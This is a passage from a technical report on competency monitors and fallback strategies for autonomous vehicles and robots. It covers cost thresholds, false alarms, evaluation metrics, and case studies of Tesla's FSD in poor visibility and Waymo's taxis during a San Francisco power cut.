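If a collision is 100 times as bad as a stop, the threshold is 1%. On a busy road, where a stop might be ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 10%. A fallback that prevents only a share *r* of failures has a threshold of *S*/(*rF*), so in the first case a stop that works half the time is worthwhile only if the probability of failure is above 2%.

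Classifiers that can refuse to answer use the same rule, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) traces to work by Chow in 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) explains that if the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for a refusal, the classifier should refuse when its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. With a *c* of 0.01, it answers only when that probability is above 99%.

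*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. Confusing 99.5% with 99.9% changes nothing, but an estimate of 99.2% when the true figure is 98% keeps the vehicle moving at twice the acceptable risk. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The engineers can allow for this by comparing the threshold with an upper limit on the failure rate, such as the one an uncertainty wrapper supplies. The vehicle will then make extra stops in conditions where the agent has never failed but the engineers have too few test cases to bring the limit below 1%.

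### The threshold in the MindfuL paper

Planer and Sierchio describe a monitor that estimates how likely the agent is to misjudge a close obstacle as far enough away for the vehicle to continue. This estimate suits their example standard of 99% detection in sunny conditions. But as they word the rule, the monitor suggests an alternative only when the agent's probability of failure is above 99%.

Under that rule, an agent with only a 2% chance of success would continue without a warning. The threshold would make sense only if the fallback were 99% as bad as the failure. The original sentence is garbled, so this may be a drafting error that isn't in the software. To fit the standard, the software would have to suggest an alternative whenever the estimated probability of detecting the obstacle in time is below 99%, which means the probability of failure is above 1%.

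If the estimates are calibrated, the cases the agent still handles will then meet the standard. However, the rule is stricter than a 99% average requires. An agent that succeeds on 99.9% of one half of its sunny drives and 98.5% of the other half averages 99.2%, but the monitor would still suggest an alternative for every drive in the second half. The operator must decide whether the 99% standard applies to the average over sunny drives or to every set of conditions within them.

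### The share of warnings that are right

Suppose the agent fails in 1% of cases, and the monitor catches 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the successes. In 10,000 cases, that gives:

| | Agent fails | Agent succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No warning | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 warnings are right, or about 15%. For a failure rate *p*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share is

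$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

To make half the warnings right, the engineers would have to cut false alarms from 5% to 0.9%.

Even so, the warnings can be worth acting on. If a failure is as bad as 100 stops, never stopping is equivalent to 10,000 stops, and so is stopping every time. Stopping only on warnings is equivalent to 1,585 stops, made up of 585 actual stops and 1,000 for the ten missed failures. But if a failure is only as bad as five stops, ignoring the monitor is equivalent to 500 stops and acting on its warnings to 635. The vehicle should act on a warning when the share of right warnings exceeds *S*/*F*. In this example, a failure must be more than 6.5 times as bad as a stop.

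The consequences of missed failures and false alarms also affect how engineers should combine warning signs. FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's next action is uncertain. It caught 91% of failures in tests. A version that raises an alarm when either sign appears catches more failures, and sooner, but gives more false alarms. Its developers suggest this version for robots whose failures could endanger people or damage expensive items.

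### When failures are cheap

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether alarms are worth acting on when a failure may lose only a few seconds, as when a robot arm fails to pick up a block. They saved the state of a simulated robot at regular points during each attempt and ran more than 128,000 replays from those points, either letting the policy continue or running a short recovery script first. They calculated the penalty for a third response, stopping and starting again, from the lengths of the attempts. The penalty was 1 unit for a reset and 0.1 for the time a typical successful attempt takes.

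One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had not moved for a while. It caught 88% of one policy's failures, but on average not until step 133 of 220. Stopping then saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets. A false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start again on a task it would have completed. With *s* as the saving per caught failure and *k* as the cost per false alarm, the break-even false-alarm rate is

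$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,s}{k} = \frac{0.137}{0.863}\cdot\frac{0.879 \times 0.09}{1.24} \approx 1\%$$

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a detector that spotted every failure at the first step would help only if its false-alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the policy and the timing of the false alarms. In the main tests, no real monitor was shown to be better than never intervening. One type did help in some tests with a deliberately weakened policy, which failed more often.

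The response to an alarm mattered as well as the alarm itself. Only 14 of one policy's 66 failures included a point at which continuing had an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. The recovery script, which paused the arm, released its grip if necessary and pulled back, raised that number to 33. But for a weakened version of the policy, the same script lowered the number from 50 to 43 of 51 failures.

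All the failures in these tests were timeouts, and the researchers chose the penalties for failures and false alarms. If each failure had also caused damage equivalent to 100 resets, and stopping had prevented that damage whenever the monitor caught the failure, the break-even rate would have risen to about 82%. It would have risen even though the penalty for a false alarm would have been about 17 resets, because the new attempt could end in the same damage. The result therefore supports calculating the penalties for each job, but it gives little guidance for a vehicle that might hit someone.

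### Slowing down and looking again

Slowing down is useful when the agent still works at close range. The small vehicle has to detect an obstacle from 20 metres away at 10 m/s, but from only 6 metres away at 5 m/s. The engineers need test results at those shorter distances to know whether slowing will help. If mud covers the lens, slowing may not help because the agent may not see the obstacle at any distance.

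The vehicle can also slow down by different amounts. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) did this with a robot arm that carried a box on a flat tray. They trained a network to estimate the risk that the box would fall, partly from the box's motion relative to the tray. The arm ran at full speed when the risk was 0 and slowed in proportion to the risk, reaching its minimum speed at 0.5. In one example, a movement was planned to take 1.2 seconds at full speed, but the box fell after 0.86 seconds. With the speed control, the arm finished safely in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly throughout would have taken at least 1.8. This one example doesn't show how often the method prevents a fall.

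Another option is to gather more data before choosing. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of failure, a collision has a loss of 100 and a stop has a loss of 1. Continuing has an expected loss of 5, so the vehicle should stop. But if a second look adds a loss of 0.1 and always reveals whether the agent is about to fail, looking first has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.15, because the vehicle then stops only one time in 20. Real second looks are less reliable, and they are worthwhile only if the result could change the decision.

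The new data must also be free of the fault that affected the old data. Ten more frames through the same dirty lens add little, while a LiDAR reading or a view from another angle may resolve the uncertainty. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) proposes that a robot that repeatedly fails to find a workable grasp should inspect the surrounding area. It also cautions that failing to see an object is different from having evidence that it isn't there.

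### Planning around weak spots

A robot with a choice of routes can avoid the places where it is likely to fail. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) represents the map as a network of locations, where each link has a travel time and a probability of failure. The planner picks the route with the lowest expected time, including delays from failures. Suppose a failure adds 600 seconds. A 60-second route with a 5% chance of failure then takes 90 seconds on average, while an 80-second route with a 0.5% chance takes 83, so the robot chooses the second route.

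Rabiee and colleagues worked with a robot that estimated distances from a pair of cameras, a method that can fail on blank walls and shiny surfaces. They trained one model to find the parts of an image where the estimates would be wrong, using a depth camera to provide the correct distances. A second model used those parts to predict whether the robot would fail. It distinguished failures that ended the task, such as collisions, from those that a person could fix, such as stopping for an obstacle that wasn't there. Neither model used the robot's location, so the robot could apply what it had learned in a new building.

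Each time the robot travels along a link, the planner updates that link's odds of failure:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{odds implied by the new images}}{\text{starting odds}}$$

If the starting probability is 1% and the images from one trip raise the estimate to 20%, equally strong evidence from the next trip raises it to 86%. This calculation treats the two trips as independent evidence, but a model that is wrong about a wall once will probably be wrong about it again, so the estimate can become too extreme.

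The researchers compared this method with a planner that counted past failures on each link, so it usually had to fail on a link before it could avoid it. The table gives travel times relative to a planner that knew the true failure probabilities. The failure totals are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Test | Method | Tasks completed | Failures avoided | Relative travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
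| Simulation, 100 tasks | Predicting from images | 97% | 75 of 78 | 1.00 |
| | Counting past failures | 83% | 61 of 78 | 1.02 |
| Real robot, maze, 11 tasks | Predicting from images | 100% | 8 of 8 | 1.04 |
| | Counting past failures | 73% | 4 of 8 | 1.22 |
| Real robot, building floor, 20 tasks | Predicting from images | 100% | 9 of 9 | 0.98 |
| | Counting past failures | 80% | 5 of 9 | 0.99 |

In simulation, the new method reduced failures from 17 to 3, or by 82%. The results on the real robot are consistent with this, though 11 successes in 11 tasks are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. The travel times cover only tasks that both methods completed. They also don't show how much longer the safe routes took than the shortest ones, because the comparison planner made detours too.

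The robot can fall back on a second route only if it has a map, such a route exists, and the prediction comes before it commits to the bad route. Conlon and colleagues' simulated delivery agent similarly chose a new destination after a surprise.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that engineers have verified. A monitor switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety, not do the same job as the high-performance one. The small vehicle's simple controller could therefore just brake in a straight line.

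The simple controller can recover only from some situations, so the monitor has to switch to it while recovery is still possible. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² needs 16.7 metres to stop, so switching to a braking controller 15 metres from a wall is too late. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to find when the monitor must switch. For simple systems, engineers can calculate the region of attraction, the set of states from which the safe controller will bring the system back to a stable state. Reachability analysis computes which states the system could enter next, but it may take too much computing time. For a rover with a camera and LiDAR, the researchers used a safety envelope, which can set limits on speed and distance to obstacles.

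They left estimates of the neural network's uncertainty for future work, so their monitors checked the machine's state, not the agent's competency. The two checks complement each other. When speed and distance are within limits but rain hides the next obstacle, a competency estimate could trigger the switch to the simple controller earlier. However, the simple controller must not depend on whatever has failed. A controller that uses the same wet camera is no safer in rain, and a proof that assumes dry brakes doesn't apply on a wet road.

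A more cautious proof lets engineers certify only a smaller region, so the monitor has to take control away from the better controller sooner. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) address this by preparing several safe controllers and working out their safe regions for the current context while the robot is running.

### Stopping or asking a person

Even stopping, which seems the safest choice, requires a suitable place. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that a stop doesn't necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of driverless cars that blocked traffic and emergency vehicles. A vehicle that can no longer see well enough to drive normally may still need to see the roadside to pull over. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven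 Architecture* (2026) explains that which equipment must keep working after a fault depends on whether the vehicle has to continue with reduced capability or only reach a safe stop.

*Automated vehicles* (2026) considers a car that has stopped in its lane, leaving a remote operator to decide what to do next. The operator might send it to the roadside or back into traffic, but moving it has risks too, so the operator may reasonably leave it where it is even if it seems able to continue.

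A person can help only if they have knowledge the robot lacks and receive enough information to use it. *InteLiPlan* (2024) describes a household-robot planner that reports what the robot sees and what went wrong, including when poor light hides an object, and makes a new plan from the person's answer. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) tested robots that ask for help only when an action fails. The fully automatic version in the comparison kept making new plans but stalled after failing to detect or grasp objects. Asking only when necessary also leaves the person free to supervise other robots, as long as several don't ask at once.

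### Choosing a course of action in unfamiliar settings

Many robots store their fallbacks in a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions. Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* that designers often have to write the recovery branches in advance. In a situation they didn't foresee, none of the branches may be suitable.

Valiente and Pilly (2024), in *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, instead used the agent's estimate of its own success to guide its choice of action. The first of their two versions added a success predictor to Dreamer-v3, an agent that learns a world model. To choose an action, the agent adjusted its internal description of the situation in whichever direction raised the predicted chance of success, then acted on the adjusted description.

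After training on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm, the agent had 20 attempts at each of ten new tasks, such as pressing a button on a coffee machine. It solved seven of the new tasks, while Dreamer-v3 without the additions solved none. This is good evidence that the additions helped, since the two agents otherwise shared the same design, but it covers only ten tasks in one simulator.

The second version used a small language model in a text-based game of household tasks. At each step, the model proposed five courses of action, a separate network scored each one's chance of success, and the agent took the first step of the highest-scoring one. After picking up a bowl, for example, it considered options that scored 0.63, 0.87 and 0.64, and chose the 0.87 option, which took the bowl to the sink. The table shows success rates on 134 new tasks. Reflexion and ReAct are language-model agents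 without such scores.

| Agent | Before practice | After five practice attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 84% | 90% |
| Reflexion | 45% | 51% |
| ReAct | 35% | 35% |

The scores probably account for only part of this lead. Valiente and Pilly also trained MUSE's language model on successful attempts, and they credit that training with some of the improvement. MUSE was already far ahead before practice, when its self-assessments were right only 60% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right about 77% of the time, judging by the reported numbers of steps. Practice raised the accuracy of the self-assessments to 85% and MUSE's success rate by 6 percentage points, but Reflexion also gained 6 points from practice without these self-assessments. Testing the same trained model without the scores would show how much they contribute.

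MUSE also picks the best option available, even if every option is bad. The bowl's score of 0.87 was good enough for a game but would be far below a 99% standard. A vehicle using this method would need the cost threshold as well, with stopping as one of the options. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of language-model agents in which better failure prediction or calibration did not guarantee better results when the system acted on its estimates.

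### Frequent switching and slow handovers

An estimate that hovers around the threshold can make an agent switch repeatedly between two behaviors. If a vehicle brakes whenever its estimated chance of success is below a single threshold of 99%, and the estimate goes from 98.9% to 99.1% and back every second, the vehicle will keep braking and accelerating, and the driver behind may not be able to react in time. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each works well alone.

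One remedy they mention is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for leaving normal operation and returning to it. The vehicle could slow down when the estimate falls below 99% and speed up again only after it has stayed above 99.5% for five seconds. The vehicle then spends more time at low speed, which engineers should count as a disadvantage of the fallback. Engineers can also blend the two controllers' commands to avoid a sudden change. Another approach is to make fewer fallbacks necessary. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier system, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller does this by passing some information to the complex one.

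Every fallback also takes time, and the warning has to come early enough to allow for it. If the monitor takes *t*<sub>m</sub> seconds to produce an estimate and the response takes *t*<sub>r</sub> seconds to begin, a vehicle that has to stop needs a warning distance of

$$D = v\,(t_m + t_r) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 10 m/s, with 0.8 seconds for MindfuL's bare estimate, 0.3 seconds for an automatic response and braking at 3 m/s², the stopping distance is 28 metres. If a person has to respond and takes eight seconds, it is 105 metres. A faster monitor barely helps when a person has to respond. *ReAP* (2026) reports a failure predictor for robot arms that takes 0.08 seconds, including the time the policy needs to choose its actions. With that delay, the stopping distance would fall to 20 metres for the automatic response but would still be 97 metres for the person.

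The vehicle therefore can't rely on a person to deal with an obstacle that its camera first detects 30 metres away. It can ask for help with slower changes, such as nightfall or a storm further along the route, and it should slow down as soon as it asks. It also has to keep control until the person confirms they have taken over, and stop by itself if the person doesn't respond. Otherwise there may be a few seconds when neither the agent nor the person is in control.

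## Measuring whether the assessments improve reliability

Once the small vehicle has a monitor, a threshold and a fallback, its engineers need to check whether the monitor's estimates are accurate and whether the vehicle fails less often than the same vehicle without these additions. An accurate estimate prevents no collisions if it comes too late for the vehicle to brake or if the operator ignores it. A monitor that warns on every image would prevent nearly all collisions by keeping the vehicle parked, even though its warnings contain no information.

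Israelsen and colleagues also treat the accuracy of competency indicators and their effect on users as separate things to validate. Accuracy was only part of DARPA's aim, since it also wanted the estimates to help operators plan missions and decide how much autonomy to give a machine.

### BAE's four measures

Planer and Sierchio define four measures for BAE's system and give scores for three of them:

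| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How well the system identifies the conditions that control the agent's competency | Over 95% |
| Correctness | How often the system predicts the agent's strategy correctly | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for the distribution of likely strategies |
| Fidelity | How often an estimate falls within the expected performance band for the conditions | 80% with a summary of a few combinations of conditions, 99% with the full learned conditions |
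| Reliability | How often the agent meets or exceeds the operator's requirements | None given |

Reliability is the only measure of how well the agent does its job, since coverage, correctness and fidelity describe the monitor. The paper gives no figure for reliability, although its title refers to enforcing it. Even a figure of, say, 97% would mean little without the agent's score when it works alone to compare it with.

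Correctness plausibly rose from 90% to 100% because the assessment predicted a distribution over strategies instead of a single strategy. Suppose the agent uses strategy 1 on 90% of dark images and strategy 3 on the other 10%, and the conditions don't indicate which it will use on a given image. The best single guess is then right 90% of the time, while a forecast of "90% strategy 1, 10% strategy 3" can be exactly right. However, Planer and Sierchio don't state how close a predicted distribution must be to the real one to count as correct, and a loose enough rule would count almost any forecast as correct.

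Fidelity is harder to interpret. It is defined as how often estimates fall inside a band, which would give a percentage. But Planer and Sierchio write that they measured it with the Brier score, an average squared error, and they don't explain how they converted one into the other.

### Why a good Brier score can show no skill

For *N* forecasts, where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the forecast probability of success and *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the Brier score is

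$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, so the simplest way to express one as a percentage is to subtract it from 1, which turns a score of 0.01 into 99%.

Suppose an agent is right 96% of the time, as MindfuL's classifier was on its training images, and a monitor forecasts 0.96 for every image. Its Brier score is

$$0.96\,(0.96-1)^2 + 0.04\,(0.96-0)^2 \approx 0.038$$

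That converts to a fidelity of 96%, which the engineers could also get by displaying the same forecast all the time. For an agent that is right 99% of the time, a constant forecast of 0.99 would reach 99%. Planer and Sierchio don't report how often their agent succeeded, so a fidelity of 99% could come from an excellent monitor or from an easy set of images.

A skill score corrects for this by comparing the monitor with a constant forecast of the agent's average success rate:

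$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{BS_{\text{monitor}}}{BS_{\text{constant}}}$$

A constant forecast has a skill of 0, and a monitor that does worse has negative skill. On new scenes, a similar baseline that always answers "correct" would have been right slightly more often than MindfuL's performance predictor.

Even a very useful monitor can have low skill. In the earlier example, a vehicle succeeds 99% of the time in sun and 80% in rain, and a fifth of its driving is in rain. A constant forecast of 95.2% has a Brier score of 0.046. A monitor that displays exactly 99% in sun and 80% in rain scores 0.040, which is a skill of only 13%. The remaining error comes from chance, because the description of a rainy scene doesn't show which one in five will go wrong. Yet the operator learns from this monitor what they most need to know, that the vehicle falls far short of the standard in rain.

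The same monitor does much better at separating successes from failures. If we pick one success and one failure at random, the success has the higher forecast 83% of the time, counting ties as half. Engineers should therefore report this ability separately from calibration. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) does so for robots that estimate their own chance of success. It also adds a second assessment, which estimates whether the first one is right.

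### A fair test

To find out whether the monitor makes the vehicle more reliable, the engineers have to run the same agent on the same kinds of drives with and without it. The drives should include conditions that neither the agent nor the monitor was trained on. The engineers should also choose the threshold and the fallback before the test drives, because otherwise they could pick whichever settings do best on those drives.

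They then count failures, needless stops and completed drives. Counting failures alone would reward the monitor that keeps the vehicle parked. A third version of the vehicle, which stops just as often but at random, shows how much of the improvement comes from the monitor's information and how much from doing less driving. Some invented results for 1,000 drives illustrate the comparison:

| Version | Failures | Justified stops | Needless stops | Completed drives |
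|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40 | 0 | 0 | 960 |
| Monitor | 10 | 30 | 60 | 900 |
| Same number of stops, at random | 36 | 4 | 86 | 874 |

The monitor prevents 30 failures but requires 90 stops, so it is worth using if a failure is more than three times as bad as a stop. Most of its benefit comes from stopping on the right drives, because random stops prevent only four failures.

In a simulator, the engineers can tell whether a stop was unnecessary by repeating the drive with the monitor switched off. On a real road, they can't see what would have happened if the car had kept going. They can instead let the monitor log its warnings without acting on them, with a safety driver on board, and see which warnings precede a failure. But these drives don't test whether the fallback works or whether sudden braking causes new accidents, so the engineers also need some drives on which the monitor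 acts.

The number of drives needed can be a serious obstacle. Suppose the agent fails on 1% of drives and the monitor halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the engineers need about 4,700 drives with the monitor and 4,700 without. Repeating identical drives in a simulator, with and without the monitor, requires fewer, because only the drives that end differently show the monitor's effect. If the monitor never causes a failure, about 1,600 drives, each run twice, would be enough.

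A few published experiments come close to this design. Rabiee and colleagues compared two ways of predicting where a robot would fail, and counted failures and completed tasks for both. In Conlon and colleagues' simulated deliveries, the agent without an assessment picked its destination at random. This is a weak baseline, because a simple rule such as driving to the nearest goal might have done better.

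### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, turn this kind of comparison into three numbers. They first define two returns for each image. The safety return *R*<sup>S</sup> adds up how safe the system is from that moment to the end of the run, and the mission return *R*<sup>M</sup> adds up its progress with the job. They compare the agent alone (*f*), the agent with its monitor (*f*, *m*) and an imaginary agent that never makes a mistake (*f*\*):

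$$\text{safety gain} = \text{average of } R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \text{average of } R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \text{average of } R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}$$

Safety gain is the danger the monitor removes, and residual hazard is the danger that remains. They add up to the danger of using the agent without the monitor. Availability cost is the useful work the monitor prevents.

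In the invented example, a drive's safety return is 0 if it ends in a failure and 1 otherwise, and its mission return is 1 only if the vehicle completes the drive. The monitor has a safety gain of 0.03, a residual hazard of 0.01 and an availability cost of 0.06. The random stops have a safety gain of 0.004 and an availability cost of 0.086.

The results depend heavily on how engineers define the returns, as Guérin and colleagues showed with a simulated car. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the car braked if its detector saw someone in its path. The monitor stopped the car when the image contrast fell too low or when detections changed implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare, rain and sensor noise, and scored the monitor in two ways:

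| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents prevented | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor prevented only half the accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80%, even though it caught about three quarters of the frames with detection errors and wrongly flagged only 6.5% of all frames. The per-frame results were better than the driving results because an alarm in this simulation stopped the car for the rest of the run. A full run lasted 220 frames, and a false-alarm rate of 6.5% means one false alarm every 15 frames on average, so most runs ended early.

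A car that could check again and drive on would lose less time. But the simulated car stopped instantly, which made the monitor look more effective than it would be with real brakes. There were also few accidents. Without the monitor, eight of the 53 runs (15%) ended in one, and the monitor prevented about four.

A false alarm can also make a system less safe. Guérin and colleagues tested a drone that had lost track of its position and had to choose a landing site in a city. A monitor re-examined each candidate site in a sharper image and rejected those that seemed to contain a road or a building. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged on the candidates it rejected, but about a third when judged on where the drone would come down. If the monitor rejected a good site and no other was available, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. A false alarm could similarly endanger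 the small vehicle by stopping it on a level crossing.

Later studies have used the same three measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them for a monitor of a driving system's perception. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which shares three authors with the 2022 paper, applies them to software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. In that study, a combination of monitors rejected about half the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. That is a large loss of availability for a component that a pilot needs at a particular moment, though the study scored images, and the software receives many images during a landing.

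Guérin and colleagues caution that a result holds only for the agent and operating conditions tested. If the test images don't represent the roads where the vehicle will drive, all three numbers can be wrong.

### Operators who receive self-assessments

When a person decides how to act on an estimate, the test has to include people. For *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online work. Each participant supervised a simulated robot as it crossed a small grid to a goal. The map showed only the area near the robot and the squares it had already explored. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure, and debris could push the robot into a neighbouring square when it was driving itself. Participants could abort the task, or switch at any time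 between letting the robot drive and steering it themselves.

Every participant did some tasks without a report and others with a message above the map that showed the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". One group saw reports based on 100 simulations of the task, while the other saw labels that the software picked at random. The researchers also varied the robot's driving, so that it followed a good policy throughout for some participants and chose a random move about half the time for the rest.

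Teams failed significantly less often with simulation-based reports than with no report. They also aborted more tasks, so some tasks that would have failed were probably aborted instead. The payment scheme deducted five bonus points for a failure and three for an abort, so someone who wouldn't steer by hand did better to abort whenever the chance of failure was above 60%. With different penalties, the same reports could have led to a different mix of failures and aborts.

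The effect on failures also looks smaller than the paper suggests. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed call it moderate and give a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. But their test statistic of 19.8 over 904 tasks gives

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{19.8}{904}} \approx 0.15$$

which researchers usually call small. Their test also treats the tasks as independent, although each person did about eight, and a careless participant could account for several failures.

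Participants took over more when the robot's reported confidence was low. The researchers measured the balance of control as the robot's moves minus the participant's, divided by the total, so 24 robot moves and 6 human moves give 0.6. This number was significantly lower after "bad" and "very bad" reports than after "good" and "very good" ones. But participants also tended to follow the random reports, so an inaccurate monitor could do more harm than none, by leading people to leave a failing robot alone or to take over from one that is doing well.

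The random reports would have made a good control group, because a warning might reduce failures by making people pay more attention, whatever it says. But the researchers left those reports out of their statistical test of failures, so the published comparison doesn't separate the effect of the information from the effect of seeing a message.

According to the paper, the simulations behind the reports used the good driving policy, and the paper mentions no separate simulations for the robot that made random moves. If there were none, the supposedly accurate reports were too optimistic for that robot.

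The reports had no significant effect on how reliable or capable participants considered the robot, but participants trusted a robot that drove well much more than one that made random moves. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, describe an online navigation study in which self-assessments led to better task performance, more informed choices about autonomy and increased trust. This may not be independent evidence, because the project summary *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making* describes a very similar grid game, also with 155 participants, and reports similar findings.

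### Trials with real robots

These online participants received only one report per task, before it began. In 2024, Conlon and colleagues demonstrated reports that were updated during the task, using a real wheeled robot. They blocked its path with a cardboard box that it could not get around by itself. When the robot stopped, its position no longer matched the forecast, so the software simulated the rest of the task again and reported "very bad confidence". The operator steered the robot around the box and handed back control. The software then reported "very good confidence", and the robot drove on to the goal.

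The researchers ran this demonstration ten times, with the paper's first author as the operator. It shows that the whole sequence works on a real machine, from surprise to new forecast to handover, but not that the reports improved anyone's decisions, because the operator had helped design the system and every run included reports. A remote operator with a video feed might also have noticed a box in front of a stationary robot without a report.

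A crew at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah tested the idea under more realistic conditions. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Designing autonomous robots for use on Mars and closer to home* (2024), six people lived there for two weeks as if on Mars, wearing spacesuits outdoors and using a 14-kilogram robot to film the surroundings. Before each task, the robot checked whether it could reach the area, avoid obstacles and get back on its remaining battery charge, then reported the result.

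After some early technical problems, the robot completed every survey the crew requested. This is encouraging because its designers were far away and could help only by email. But the robot did no comparison surveys with its reports switched off, so we can't tell whether the reports contributed. The surveys may also have been well within the robot's abilities. Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues (2025) later published a journal article on the deployment, *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration*.

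Another study, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, had 21 people work with a live robot that revised its predictions during the task. The aim was to learn whether the updates help people divide their attention between the robot and other work. This would be useful even if the robot failed just as often, because an operator who can safely look away from one robot can supervise several. The project's summary lists no results.

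### Tesla in poor visibility

Deployed vehicles meet far more varied conditions than any of these experiments covered. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires constant human supervision. The investigation followed four reported crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The agency set out to examine whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, which is what a competency monitor is meant to do.

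In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency was concerned that, in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's software for detecting degraded camera performance failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but it isn't a finding that the vehicles are defective.

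The agency described what this report calls missed failures and late warnings. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second covers 240 metres in the eight seconds a driver might need to take over. A test that scores each image would count a correct warning one second before impact as a success, though it would hardly help the driver.

The crashes can show that such failures happen, but not how often. Investigators learn about a crash in fog, but they usually get no report of a drive on which the software warned the driver in time. Ten missed failures would be alarming if the cameras had lost their view 20 times, but much less so if they had lost it 200,000 times. The crashes also can't show how many more there would have been without the warning function. Answering that would take records of every drive in poor visibility, including the warnings, the driver's response and the outcome.

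### Waymo during a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some of the answers.

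Asking a person is a reasonable fallback for one uncertain car, but it caused trouble when many cars asked at once for the same reason. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, 50 requests are waiting after ten minutes, and a car that asks then waits two and a half minutes at the junction. Tests of a single car would miss this delay, however many dark junctions they included, because the staff would answer each request immediately.

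Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. It planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce needless stops, but it also removes a human check in some cases. The effect on safety depends on how often the person answering the requests would have caught a mistake.

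The 7,000 crossings don't show whether the cars needed to ask staff for confirmation, because Waymo's explanation didn't state how many crossings involved a request or how often staff told a car to wait. If staff approved every request, the cars were probably too cautious, but if they refused one in 50, dropping the requests could be dangerous. Waymo could estimate how often the answers changed what the cars did by comparing each car's intended action with the answer it received. It could then simulate a citywide outage to find out how many requests its staff can handle.
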